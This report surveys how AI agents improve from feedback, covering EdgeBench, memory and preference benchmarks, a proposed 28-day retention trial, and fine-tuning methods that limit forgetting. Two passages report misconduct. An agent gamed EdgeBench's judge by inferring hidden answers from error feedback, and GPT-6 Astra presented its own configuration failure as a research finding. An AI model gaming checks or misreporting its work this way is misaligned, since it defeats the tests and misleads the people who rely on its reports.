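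Testers could separate these explanations by having the same models play both games, with and without notes, in runs of two and ten playthroughs. If notes helped as much in the short runs as in the long ones, they would mainly be helping agents keep track of the current game. It would also be useful to test the sequel to Slay the Spire, which models know less about but which gives the same clear feedback as the original.

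## Improvement over hours of feedback on one task

In much professional work, someone spends days on one report or program, revising it in response to a client's comments or test results rather than starting over. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, built *EdgeBench* to measure how agents improve over this kind of long effort.

The benchmark has 134 tasks: 39 in science and machine learning, 36 in software engineering, 19 in optimisation (such as routing delivery vehicles), 19 in professional work, 13 in formal mathematics and 8 in games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours, and the experiments total about 38,000 hours. The tasks with a recorded estimate would take a human expert 57.2 hours on average.

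An agent can test its own work any number of times, for instance by running a program and reading the errors. It can also submit the work to a judge, a separate system that runs hidden tests and returns a score, a verdict or a diagnosis. The testing software also scores the work at regular intervals without telling the agent, so the record covers the time between submissions.

The professional tasks include writing a compliance report on a cross-border commission payment, setting five parallel English exams, and telling genuine storm-damage claims from organised fraud. Many have detailed marking criteria and several rounds of comments, which Zhu and colleagues designed to resemble a client's reviews. These tasks are the closest in the benchmark to Patel correcting an editor's work, though a simulated client is probably more consistent than most real ones. According to the benchmark's website,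 ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), the public release contains 51 of the 134 tasks but only 4 of the 19 professional ones, so outsiders can check few of these.

### The average curve

For each model, Zhu and colleagues average the best score so far over all the tasks and fit this curve, which they call a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time since the agent started, S(t) is the average best score so far, out of 100, and S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches. At time t_mid, the denominator equals 2, so the curve is at half of that ceiling. A larger β concentrates more of the progress around t_mid.

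For Claude Opus 4.8, the rounded values S_max = 55, t_mid = 0.8 hours and β = 1 reproduce the published averages to within half a point. After four hours, t_mid / t is 0.2, so the curve gives 55 / 1.2 = 45.8. The measured average was 45.7. After eight hours, the curve gives 50.0. On this curve, extending a run from 12 to 24 hours would add less than two points. Longer runs, of 28 hours on 80 tasks and 72 hours on 18 tasks, followed curves of the same shape.

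The formula starts every agent at zero because it has not yet submitted anything. The steep early part of the curve therefore includes the time a model needs to produce a decent first attempt, and that time depends heavily on what the model could already do.

The curve fits the averages almost perfectly. R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, averages 0.998 across five models. The fit is this close partly because a best score so far can never fall, and because averaging over 134 tasks, with three runs of each, smooths out the jumps. If every task were a single puzzle worth either 0 or 100 points, and the agent solved different puzzles at different times, the average would climb smoothly even though each puzzle's score jumped straight from 0 to 100.

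Real tasks can be nearly as uneven. In one run, GPT-5.5's task was to use raw detector data to reconstruct the first gravitational wave detected. Its best score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the score by at least a tenth of a point. The biggest jump, from 52.3 to 59.7, came between the fourth and fifth hours, when the agent calibrated its model of the two objects that produced the wave. On a task about pricing property insurance, all five models ended with exactly 28 points. Someone who knew only the average curve could not have predicted either result.

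Zhu and colleagues also fitted each curve to the first six and a half hours of data and predicted the rest, with a typical error below one point. But Claude Opus 4.8 gained only 3.2 points between hours 6 and 12, so there was little improvement left to predict.

### Differences between models

The table shows average scores over all the tasks. The last column is the difference between the scores at 2 and 12 hours.

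| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours | Gain after hour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher in two hours than either of two Chinese models, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did in twelve. Most of the gap in scores between the models had appeared by the two-hour mark. After that, GLM-5.1 gained almost as much as GPT-5.5. Frequent service interruptions in the later hours may have limited GPT-5.4's gains.

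The models' final scores also varied much less in professional work (37.0 to 47.0) than in formal mathematics (14.1 to 55.0).

To compare older and newer releases, Zhu and colleagues picked 18 tasks on which models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points. They defined a model's learning speed as how much its score rose in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. A trend line through the leading models shows learning speed doubling about every three months. A larger share of the newer models' submissions improved the score, so their faster gains did not come only from submitting more often.

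Choosing tasks with similar starting scores removes only some of the effect of prior ability. If two AI models start with equally low scores, the one that knows more about groundwater will still make better use of feedback that its groundwater model is wrong. With 93 points still to earn, a gain over two hours also reflects general competence at finishing difficult work. The trend is good evidence that newer models turn feedback into results faster, but much weaker evidence that they are better at learning what they didn't know.

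### Search or learning

An agent's best score can rise over time through search, which means making more attempts and keeping the best one, or through learning, which means using what happened in earlier attempts to make later ones better.

Zhu and colleagues have a theory of why the curve has its particular shape. They picture a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned, then

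dx / d(ln t) = β x (1 − x)

The agent improves slowly at first because it has little to build on, and slowly at the end because there is little left to improve. The theory uses the logarithm of time because it assumes that each step up in difficulty multiplies the searching required. It also requires the tasks to have similar midpoints and speeds, and the paper presents it as only one possible mechanism.

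An agent that never learns could produce the same curve. Suppose it solves each task by luck, at a constant rate of r per hour, so that its chance of having solved the task by time t is 1 − e^(−rt). Some tasks are easier than others, so r varies. If r follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 / t_mid, the average share of tasks solved is

t / (t + t_mid) = 1 / (1 + t_mid / t)

This is exactly the log-sigmoid with β = 1, the value that fits Claude Opus 4.8. Real tasks may not be distributed this way, but neither the curve's shape nor the quality of its fit is enough to show that anything was learned. The log-sigmoid's typical error was 0.390 points, compared with 0.404 for a Weibull curve, and the Weibull family includes the curve produced by pure repeated guessing at a single task. Zhu and colleagues agree that the fits are too close to decide between the leading curves.

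To separate the two explanations, they tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 tasks, using 12 hours in two different ways. In one, it worked continuously and kept its files, its history and all the feedback. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, lost everything between them, and was scored on the best one. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 and the best of six attempts averaged 36.1, so luck over repeated attempts does not explain all of the improvement.

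But the separate attempts also lost the unfinished work. Even an agent that remembered everything from its earlier attempts would have had to redo that work. The extra 6.9 points therefore reflect both knowing more about the task and having more of it done.

Another of their experiments comes closer to separating these. On 14 tasks, the software restarted agents with an empty context window at least every two hours, but kept their working files and a progress file containing the judge's feedback. GPT-5.5 averaged 43.4 this way and 42.6 in one continuing session, and GPT-5.4 averaged 27.6 and 26.1. These differences are too small to mean much, but losing the conversation evidently did no harm on average. The files contained what the agents needed, either as half-built solutions or as written lessons. Deleting one and keeping the other would show which mattered more.

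Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher after two hours on a set of 42 tasks when it had a context window of a million tokens instead of 200,000. By hour 12, the lead had shrunk to 4.4 points. If the larger window helped mainly by preserving many hours of experience, the lead should have grown.

### Whether the lessons transfer

What an agent learns from feedback may not help it on the next task. While Zhu and colleagues were developing the benchmark, an agent that was supposed to simulate the flow of a fluid past a cylinder instead used the reported errors from more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers. It stored them in a table and got a perfect score, while the best honest simulation scored 0.165 out of 1. What the agent had learned about the judge would not help it with another cylinder. In a walking simulation, a controller scored 301.5 on the one course the judge used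 but averaged about 12 over 100 others. Zhu and colleagues revised or dropped the affected tasks and began using several hidden courses for tasks with random elements.

A transfer test would give the agent a second task. EdgeBench already has suitable tasks, including three about contaminated groundwater at the same site: finding the source, planning the clean-up and spotting faulty sensors. An agent could spend 12 hours finding the source. The tester would then freeze its notes and tools, and give the clean-up task to both the agent and a fresh copy of the same model. If the first 12 hours had been only search, the fresh copy would do equally well. If the agent had learned something general about the site, it would start with a higher score than the fresh copy or reach half its ceiling sooner (a smaller t_mid).

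A third copy should get notes from an unrelated task, to check whether the benefit came only from knowing how the judge works. A fourth could get the first agent's programs without its notes, to separate the benefit of reusable tools from the benefit of lessons. An employer would value both, but only the lessons would help when the next task needed a different program.

Two optimisation tasks partly test whether agents learn from earlier problems. Each contains six problems, and techniques from the easier ones help with the harder ones. However, the published scores are totals and include no comparison with an agent that attempts the later problems without having worked on the earlier ones. Qin and colleagues did make such a comparison in their machine-learning series, where experience gave agents an early lead that had almost disappeared by the deadline.

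### Parameter Golf

Anthropic's comparison of Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.7 raises the same question on a single task. Lance Martin, an Anthropic engineer, described the comparison in *Designing loops with Fable 5* in June 2026. Design Hub's *Why Prompting Isn’t Enough* and AI Architecture Hub's *How to Build Self‑Correcting Loops with Claude Code’s Fable 5* summarise his piece.

The task, Parameter Golf, is to train the best possible model in ten minutes on eight H100 chips, keeping the model's finished size under 16 megabytes. The agent edits the training program, runs it, reads the results and decides what to try next. It worked for up to eight hours per session. A separate grading agent checked nine criteria, one of which was completing 20 experiments, and let the session end only when the agent had met them all.

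Claude Fable 5 improved the training process about six times as much as Claude Opus 4.7. Opus 4.7 found a small improvement early and spent the remaining time on minor adjustments, as Data Science Dojo's *Claude Fable 5* also describes. Claude Fable 5 made structural changes to the model and persisted when they went wrong at first.

This suggests that Claude Fable 5 searches better. It tries bolder ideas and doesn't abandon them after one bad result. It may also have learned from its failures, but both models could build on their earlier experiments, so one can't tell from this comparison how much learning contributed. A fairer test of learning would compare Claude Fable 5 with and without the record of its past experiments. To test transfer, one could then halve the size limit or change the training text and see whether the experienced agent needed fewer than 20 experiments to get as far.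 The sixfold ratio also depends on how little Claude Opus 4.7 achieved, and Martin was writing about his employer's new product.

### A job made of separate assignments

Some jobs consist of a few long projects with automatic tests, such as making a trading system faster. For these jobs, improvement within a task may be most of what an employer needs. An agent that keeps finding better solutions for 12 hours is useful there even if it remembers nothing afterwards.

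Most jobs offer far less feedback per assignment. GPT-5.5 submitted its gravitational-wave analysis 224 times, about once every three minutes, and roughly seven in eight submissions brought no meaningful improvement. No client would read that many drafts. Patel's editor gets a few comments on each video and has to make the most of them, partly by working out which will apply to the next video.

EdgeBench starts every task afresh, so it cannot show whether an agent would need the same comments again on later tasks. An agent could follow the average curve exactly on each of fifty assignments and still have the same t_mid on the fiftieth as on the first. Its client would then have to repeat the same corrections on every assignment.

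## Whether feedback is kept for weeks and months

Employers expect workers to remember corrections for months. Patel's standard for an AI video editor is that after six months it should understand his preferences as well as a human hire would, which is stricter than any test of improvement within a day. In 2025, Claude 4 Opus could technically rewrite his transcripts, but he still hired a person because the model couldn't learn his preferences over time.

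### Recalling a correction and acting on it

Suppose the employer tells the editing agent not to start a clip halfway through a guest's answer. A month later, a tester could ask the agent what the employer said about starting clips. A correct reply shows that the correction is still in the agent's notes and that the agent can retrieve it when asked directly. But when the agent is cutting a clip, nobody asks, so it has to notice for itself that the correction applies and follow it. It could answer the tester correctly and still repeat the mistake. Similarly, one scaffold in Continual-ARC stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but usually failed to load the right one.

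Most memory benchmarks, like the quiz, test systems by asking questions. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) summarises several of them. LoCoMo mainly has systems answer questions about long conversations and summarise events. LongMemEval adds questions that draw on several sessions, concern facts that have changed, or should be declined because the history doesn't contain the answer. LongMemEval-V2 also uses questions, but they cover an agent's own work on websites, including the failures it keeps running into.

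Questions in these benchmarks also depend on little history. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) found that, on average across benchmarks, a system needs information from about one earlier session to answer a question. LongMemEval revises a fact in at most two sessions before asking about it, and PersonaMem revises it in at most three. An employer might revise the same instruction more often than that in six months.

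*After the Fix* (2026) gets closer to what an employer wants to know, which is whether an accepted correction improves the next case or has to be given again. The agent receives the record of an earlier task, either unchanged or with the accepted correction, and then does a new task, which is the same in both conditions. The difference between the results shows what the correction added beyond the experience of the first task. The feedback is simulated, but the comparison would work equally well with feedback from a real employer.

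### MemoryBench

In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether systems improve through user feedback. They combined 11 existing datasets into a benchmark of about 20,000 cases in two languages. The cases include legal work, academic work, creative writing and questions about long conversations. Of the cases they used, four fifths were for training and one fifth for testing. The system receives feedback only on the training cases, so to do better on the test it has to learn something that also applies to new cases.

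The users are simulated. If a task has a correct answer, a program compares the system's answer with it and chooses a suitable reaction. For open-ended tasks, a language model plays a user with a particular background and level of expertise, who writes a criticism and may continue the conversation. The simulator can also press "like", "dislike" or "copy". Ai and colleagues asked people to compare the simulated feedback with human-written feedback, and those people had difficulty telling them apart. The wording is therefore believable, but real employers may be vaguer, less consistent or slower to complain.

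The main experiments tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on its own and with memory. The memory was either plain retrieval, which searches past material for relevant passages, or one of three more elaborate systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS). Versions with memory mostly did better than the model alone, so the feedback was useful. But none of the three elaborate systems consistently beat plain retrieval, and the model alone did best on tasks with short prompts and long answers. Scores also fluctuated considerably as feedback accumulated, especially in legal and academic work.

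The elaborate systems were also slow. MemoryOS usually needed more than 17 seconds per case just to store what had happened, and Mem0 couldn't process the longest conversations in a reasonable time.

Ai and colleagues think the problem is that these systems treat everything they store as facts. Feedback is mostly about how to do a task, which psychologists call procedural knowledge, and a system has to work out what the feedback implies for the next task. The elaborate systems beat keyword retrieval only on the LoCoMo questions, which test whether a system can recall information rather than whether it can use criticism to improve.

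MemoryBench provides little evidence about retention over months. It delivers feedback in batches, with no days or unrelated projects in between. In the main experiments, the feedback was on answers the model had given earlier without any memory, so a system never found out whether its own attempt to follow a criticism had worked. Ai and colleagues also ran experiments in which systems received feedback on their own latest answers, but they reported results only for systems fast enough to finish within a day. Leading agents in December 2026 are also far more capable than Qwen3-8B.

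### Newer tests of repeated mistakes and preferences

*Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (October 2026) measures whether a corrected mistake stays corrected. In its method, an agent repairs its own mistake, saves a lesson and is then given the same task again. Of the mistakes the agent repaired, 76.9% stayed fixed through a second encounter and 67.3% through a third, compared with 52.4% and 42.9% for the base agent.

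The base agent's results illustrate why a mistake that doesn't come back is only weak evidence of learning. An agent can succeed on a retry by luck and then happen to succeed again. The new method's advantage may also be less certain than it looks. Counts of 35 out of 52 and 9 out of 21 would produce exactly the percentages for the third encounter, and if the samples were that small, chance could account for a good part of the difference. The agent also repeated the same task each time, whereas an employer's corrections have to carry over to new work.

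Two experiments from January 2026 tested feedback on related tasks. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool*, agents saved criticism from a simulated judge to files. After two rounds, they did at least as well as agents that criticised and revised their own work at every step. But each sequence had only three tasks, and each model completed only 15 in all.

*MultiSessionCollab* (2026) included real people, who worked with an agent over several sessions on coding and other tasks and rated how well it remembered their preferences. Agents with memory improved relative to agents without it, and their notes about each user became more detailed. This is encouraging because the people noticed the difference. But the experimenters assigned some of the preferences, and people may be more tolerant of a lapse when the preference isn't their own.

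Of the 2026 benchmarks, *Why Bother Me Again?* probably comes closest to the relationship between an employer and an assistant. It covers users' preferences about how an agent behaves while it works, rather than about content, such as what food to order. The agent has to infer these preferences from the user's reactions to its behaviour, and they differ between situations and change after particular events. *Why Bother Me Again?* found that, across four memory systems and four models, memory was still not good enough for an agent to adapt reliably.

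### Agents that worked for months

Most evidence from longer deployments does not address whether agents retain feedback. *Voice Agents* (2026), a review published in November, describes Cog-TiPRO, a study that recorded the daily voice-assistant commands of fifteen older adults at home for eighteen months. That is three times as long as Patel's trial period, but the researchers were looking for cognitive changes in the participants. The review also covers a field experiment in which a voice agent interviewed job applicants. More applicants received offers and started work, and those hired stayed longer, with no measured loss of productivity. Neither study tested whether an agent kept a correction from one session to the next.

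*Learning on the Job* (2026) is more relevant to how agents could learn in such a deployment. It found that agents with fixed weights can learn from feedback in their ordinary work. The stored lessons remained useful when the researchers transferred them between models, in both directions. Over six months, an employer would need lessons to transfer, because suppliers replace their models so often. Epoch AI, for instance, graded Claude Fable 5.1 in October 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November.

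Nobody appears to have published a proper measurement of whether an agent in daily use still follows a correction a month or more after receiving it once. Companies that sell agents could probably find out from their own records.

### A 28-day trial

The following proposed trial is based on Patel's claim. It uses an editing job, but any job in which the employer has particular preferences would work.

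1. **Find suitable corrections.** In a pilot, the employer identifies 60 preferences that capable newcomers usually violate. General good practice doesn't count, because a model may already know it.
2. **Correct each mistake once.** The employer uses ordinary language, such as "this clip starts too late to make sense", and doesn't add the point to the standing instructions.
3. **Interpose other work.** The agent continues with a normal load of assignments, including some for other clients with different tastes.
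4. **Retest after 1, 7 and 28 days.** Each retest covers 20 of the corrections, using new assignments in which nobody mentions them.
5. **Run the comparisons.** A copy of the same agent does the same work as a stateless baseline. Several new employees also do the work and receive the same corrections.
6. **Grade blind.** Two raters judge whether each result follows the preference, without knowing who produced it or on which day.

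Each retest needs its own 20 corrections because a test can act as a reminder. An employee who has to choose where to start a clip on day 7 may remember the rule better on day 28. The tester could avoid this with an agent by testing a copy and then deleting it, but not with a person.

An agent left idle for 28 days would probably do as well on the last day as on the first, because its saved notes don't change with time. It is more likely to lose a correction when compaction drops it, when hundreds of newer notes make it hard to find, or, if the system updates its weights, when later training overwrites it. The report of the trial should therefore give the number of assignments and compactions before each retest. People forget with time as well as with workload, so they need to work through the same schedule as the agent.

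Testers could also give another copy of the agent all 60 corrections in its instructions for the whole test. If that copy followed the corrections and the ordinary agent didn't, the ordinary agent would be failing to keep them or to find them. If both failed, the agent couldn't apply the corrections even when they were in its instructions, so a better memory wouldn't help.

Suppose the agent still follows 12 of the 20 corrections on day 28. That is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of

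1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 20) ≈ 0.21

or about 21 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 81%, which is the difference between an assistant who needs constant reminders and a fairly good one. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take more than 90 corrections per retest.

Now suppose the copy without memory follows 6 of the 20 corrections by chance. The gain is 30 points, and the normalized gain is 30 / 70, or 43%. But the margin of error on the difference between two such results is about 29 points, so the trial would barely establish that the agent had retained anything. Comparing the two copies on each correction would help somewhat, since some preferences are easier to satisfy by accident than others.

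Even these margins may be too narrow, because the formula assumes that the agent keeps or loses each correction independently, and a single bad compaction could wipe out ten at once. Repeating the trial with several employers would be better than collecting a very long list of corrections from one. The trial also needs several new employees, since a single hire might be unusually attentive.

A 28-day trial is too short to show how the agent would do over six months. If its results fell between day 7 and day 28, the employer would have good reason to doubt that it could last until June. If they stayed level, the trial should continue, preferably through at least one change of model.

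### When old feedback should lapse

An agent that follows every correction forever would also be a bad employee. The employer may want short clips in January and longer ones in April, and may not remember having asked for short ones. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey, explains that a preference, unlike a fact, acts as a standing instruction. The survey criticised preference benchmarks for treating stronger adherence as always better. It reported no known benchmark at the time that rewarded an agent for correctly declining to apply a lapsed preference.

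Two later benchmarks test whether assistants stop relying on outdated preferences. In *MemSyco-Bench* (July 2026), a grader checks whether the assistant follows a user's newer preference or an outdated one. *PersonaMem-v3* (August 2026) also covers preferences that expire without a replacement. A user might spend weeks planning a cruise and then lose interest, and a good assistant should stop bringing it up. Mem0 combined with retrieval did worst on this test, scoring 56.9% and relying on the outdated preference 51.4% of the time.

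Plain retrieval, which was hard to beat in MemoryBench, seems poorly suited to this problem. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) follows a user whose food preferences change over a series of orders. An agent that maintained a summary crossed out the user's old liking for spicy food and pork, added new preferences, and kept lasting requirements, such as delivery within 30 minutes. The retrieval system returned whichever old records most resembled the current request and had no way to rank outdated ones lower. This example covers only one user, but the explanation is convincing, because a search for similar text finds a withdrawn instruction as readily as a valid one.

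An agent may do better to keep an old preference on record, marked as retracted, than to delete it. *HabitusMem* (2026) describes one case in which an agent did this and could then recognise the old preference in three different wordings and avoid acting on it. It needed the record to recognise the preference, and without the mark it might have chosen options the user no longer wanted. A human editor similarly remembers that the boss used to like fast cuts but no longer does.

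The 28-day trial can include this by adding ten corrections that the employer withdraws on day 14. Some should be withdrawn explicitly and others through a wider change, such as a move from short clips to full episodes, which makes much of the advice about clips irrelevant. The two kinds of result need separate scores, as these invented numbers show.

| Agent | Valid corrections followed | Withdrawn corrections still followed | Correct decisions out of 30 |
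|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 21 |
| Y | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 | 19 |

Agent Y has the better memory, and a test of adherence alone would rank it far ahead. But it would exasperate an employer who had just changed direction. It would be the better choice in a stable job where feedback is rarely withdrawn.

### How quickly people improve

Patel's six months is a reasonable guess at how long a person takes to learn a job, but output records can provide a more reliable estimate. The economists Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied one of the largest sets of such records. It covered 5,179 customer-support workers, some of whom had help from an AI assistant (*Empowering Business Transformation*, 2023). Their main measure of output was the number of problems a worker resolved per hour (*Generative AI in Action*, 2026).

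Averaging that number for each month since hiring gives a learning curve for people, if it includes only workers without the AI assistant. The curve also has to follow the same people throughout, because if struggling workers leave early, the average rises even when nobody gets better. This is a concern in customer support.

An AI agent doing the same work should have its own curve. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new employee resolves 10 cases a day in the first month and 14 in the sixth, while an agent goes from 13 to 13.5. The agent would be ahead for most of that time but would improve by only 4%, compared with the employee's 40%. An employer who needed someone for three months should choose the agent, but the employee might be the better choice over several years.

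The AI assistant in the study helped newer and less skilled workers considerably but made little difference to the most experienced ones. The economists' evidence suggests that it passed on the methods of more capable colleagues. Some of what people learn in their first months is therefore the same for everyone in the job, and a system can learn it from other workers' records. That supports Amodei's view that reading can replace much experience. The study gives less reason to expect that a system can learn one employer's personal tastes this way, because colleagues' records don't contain them and the number of problems resolved hardly reflects them.

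### Grading against an employer's own standard

Judging a video or a research article requires a different measure from cases per hour, and Epoch AI has developed one for its own work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded AI output by the criteria Epoch AI applies to its employees. Mantell and Stewart report that six models were given 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to AI.

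Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the models were 65% of the way to automating the work, because the criteria they met may have been the easier ones. Someone would have had to reject or revise every result. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing. On the other hand, Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try.

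The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), had a similar outcome, with none of six models meeting the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Epoch AI's overall index of benchmark results.

These were tests of ability, and the models could have failed them for reasons unrelated to memory. But one result bears on learning an employer's taste. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer produced a clean, simple one. Hong and colleagues also observed that models were generally weak at picking up patterns from examples. To test whether feedback lasts, a designer could tell the model that its chart shows too much, give it a month of other work, and then ask for a graphic on a new subject. Graders who didn't know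 who had made it could apply the same criteria as before and check whether it was cluttered too.

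## Whether learning must change the model's weights

Most agents tested on repeated work carry their experience forward as text, in a context window or in notes, while their weights stay fixed. Some people regard this as a workaround that can never amount to learning a job. Others think only the agent's performance matters, however it improves.

### The dispute over text

Patel thought that turning "rich tacit experience" into a text summary would work badly outside software engineering. Summaries also lose information that is easy to put into words. *Learning on the Job* cites a study by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and dropped rules about how the agent should behave. Better summaries could fix that, but they couldn't preserve a skill that nobody can describe.

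*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a more general argument. Suppose a model knows no linear algebra but has textbooks on it in its context window. The model produces each token in a single pass through the network, and in every pass the frozen network has to make sense of the textbooks from scratch. If it can't, writing notes won't help, because they will be just as unintelligible on the next pass. A person with the same books and a notepad would make progress.

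The argument's weak point is its claim about the notes. A model could write notes in terms it already understands and build on them, much as GPT-6 Astra invented a shorthand for the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. But those games have only a few rules, whereas linear algebra has many concepts that depend on one another. The argument may therefore hold for whole subjects but not for most of what a new employee has to learn. Researchers could test it by removing one subject from a model's training data and seeing how much of that subject the model can learn from textbooks.

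Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that the ability Patel describes doesn't matter for the current course of AI progress. Transformer quotes him as saying that if developers keep scaling up their systems, they will get "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". On this view, an agent with enough context and enough intelligence to use it would look like a colleague who learns. Because this is a prediction about behaviour, behavioural tests can refute it. The frozen systems on Continual Learning Bench achieved at most about a quarter of the possible improvement, but they were much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

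### How new training overwrites old knowledge

When a developer fine-tunes a released model, each step of training moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error on the new examples:

new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in the weight)

A standard language model uses the weights in its large feed-forward layers to process every token. A training step that improves the answer to one question can therefore change the answers to many others, and the error on the new examples does not measure these changes.

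Training a model on a new example can make it get an old one wrong. Suppose a model has only two weights and outputs w₁a + w₂b. It has learned to output 10 when a and b are both 1, using the weights 4 and 6. The developer now trains it to output 7 when a is 1 and b is 0. Because b is 0, training changes only the first weight, from 4 to 7. The model then gets the new example right but outputs 13 for the old one. Training on both examples together would find the weights 7 and 3, which fit both.

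Mixing old examples with new ones during training, which researchers call replay, reduces forgetting, but the amount of old material to replay grows as the model gains experience. With low-rank adaptation, a developer can restore the old model by removing the added weights. While those weights are in use, though, they affect the processing of every token and can still interfere with what the model learned earlier.

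The brain handles this differently, as Transformer explains. The hippocampus quickly stores new memories in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, while the neocortex changes gradually.

### Changing a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning is also meant to keep new knowledge separate from old. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) used a model with 1.3 billion weights in which a table of a million memory slots replaces one of the 22 feed-forward layers. Each slot has a key, which determines when the model uses the slot, and a value, which is what the slot contributes. The layer makes only 128 lookups per token.

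For each batch of new text, Lin and colleagues count how often the model uses each slot and calculate

score = (slot's share of all uses in the batch) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1))

where N is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text and n is how many of those batches used the slot. A high score means that the model uses the slot often for this text but rarely for anything else. Training changes the values in the highest-scoring slots, 500 of them when the batch teaches a single fact, and everything else stays frozen.

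In the main experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another from paraphrased statements. It could learn one of them, that the cat in the sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna, with changes to just 25 slots. Lin and colleagues then measured how much worse the model had become at answering a separate set of general-knowledge questions.

| Method | What training changes | Fall in score on other questions |
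|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 89% |
| Low-rank adaptation | A small set of added weights | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | Values in 500 memory slots | 11% |

The difference in forgetting is impressive because the three methods taught the new facts about equally well. But the scores fell from a low starting point, since the ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on the other questions even when training was too gentle to have much effect. The size of the advantage also depends on the optimiser, which sets the size of each training step. When Lin and colleagues used the sparse method's optimiser for low-rank adaptation, one setting lowered the score on other questions by only about a third, though the model learned fewer of the new facts.

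They acknowledge that looking facts up is already a natural solution for this kind of task. A note could easily hold a cat's name. They eventually want an agent that gets better at coding through experience, but they have not tested that.

Their method also needs a model with a memory layer. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, added such layers to an existing open model with half a billion weights, then trained the new layers to restore the model's general ability. The model learned new facts with little forgetting, but the best rule for choosing slots differed between two sets of questions, so an employer would not know in advance which rule to use.

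### Using the model as its own teacher

Self-distillation can change every weight but controls what the model trains on. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use one model in two roles. The student sees a question and writes an answer. The teacher sees the same question along with an expert's answer, and calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token at every point in the student's answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, reducing

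L = D(student given the question ‖ teacher given the question and the expert's answer)

where D measures the distance between two sets of probabilities. The teacher's weights follow the student's slowly, as a moving average, because training became unstable when the two were identical.

Ordinary fine-tuning makes a model imitate the expert's wording, which may be very different from its own. The teacher stays closer to the model's usual way of answering, so the student has less to change. The table shows percentage scores for a model with seven billion weights, which averaged 65.5 on six tests of older abilities before training.

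| New skill | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Self-distillation | Older abilities after ordinary fine-tuning | Older abilities after self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

With self-distillation, models learned each skill better and forgot almost nothing on average. One model also learned all three skills in turn without losing the earlier ones. Some abilities still declined. After the science training, the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8, compared with 35.3 after ordinary fine-tuning. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test low-rank adaptation, which uses fewer computing resources, so their results don't show whether self-distillation causes less forgetting than that method.

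The method takes about four times as long as ordinary fine-tuning and depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its context. With a three-billion-weight model, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the science questions. It beat ordinary fine-tuning by four points with a seven-billion-weight model and by seven points with a 14-billion-weight model, so it may work better still with leading models.

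It also needs expert answers, about 20,000 of them for the medical skill. Patel gives his editors nothing like that.

Self-distillation changes a model's weights so that it can do without a text what it could already do with that text in its context. In a test on disasters in 2025, the trained model answered 89% of questions completely correctly, while the original model got 91% when given the relevant article. Self-distillation helps little with Patel's saxophone example, because the lesson still has to start as text. *Cortex* (2026), which also moves material from the context into the weights, acknowledges that experience no usable text can convey may require other methods. It sees an advantage in changing the weights because a model can then draw on experience without first identifying the relevant memory.

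*Learning without Overwriting* (Uemura and Suzuki, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation for the reduced forgetting. It models reasoning as a route through a network of steps, a few of which are difficult. If the teacher's hints cover only the difficult steps, self-distillation changes only the weights involved in choosing them. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights all along the route and can overwrite what earlier tasks need. The proof assumes that similar tasks never require different difficult steps from the same point, which can be false in a job when a procedure changes.

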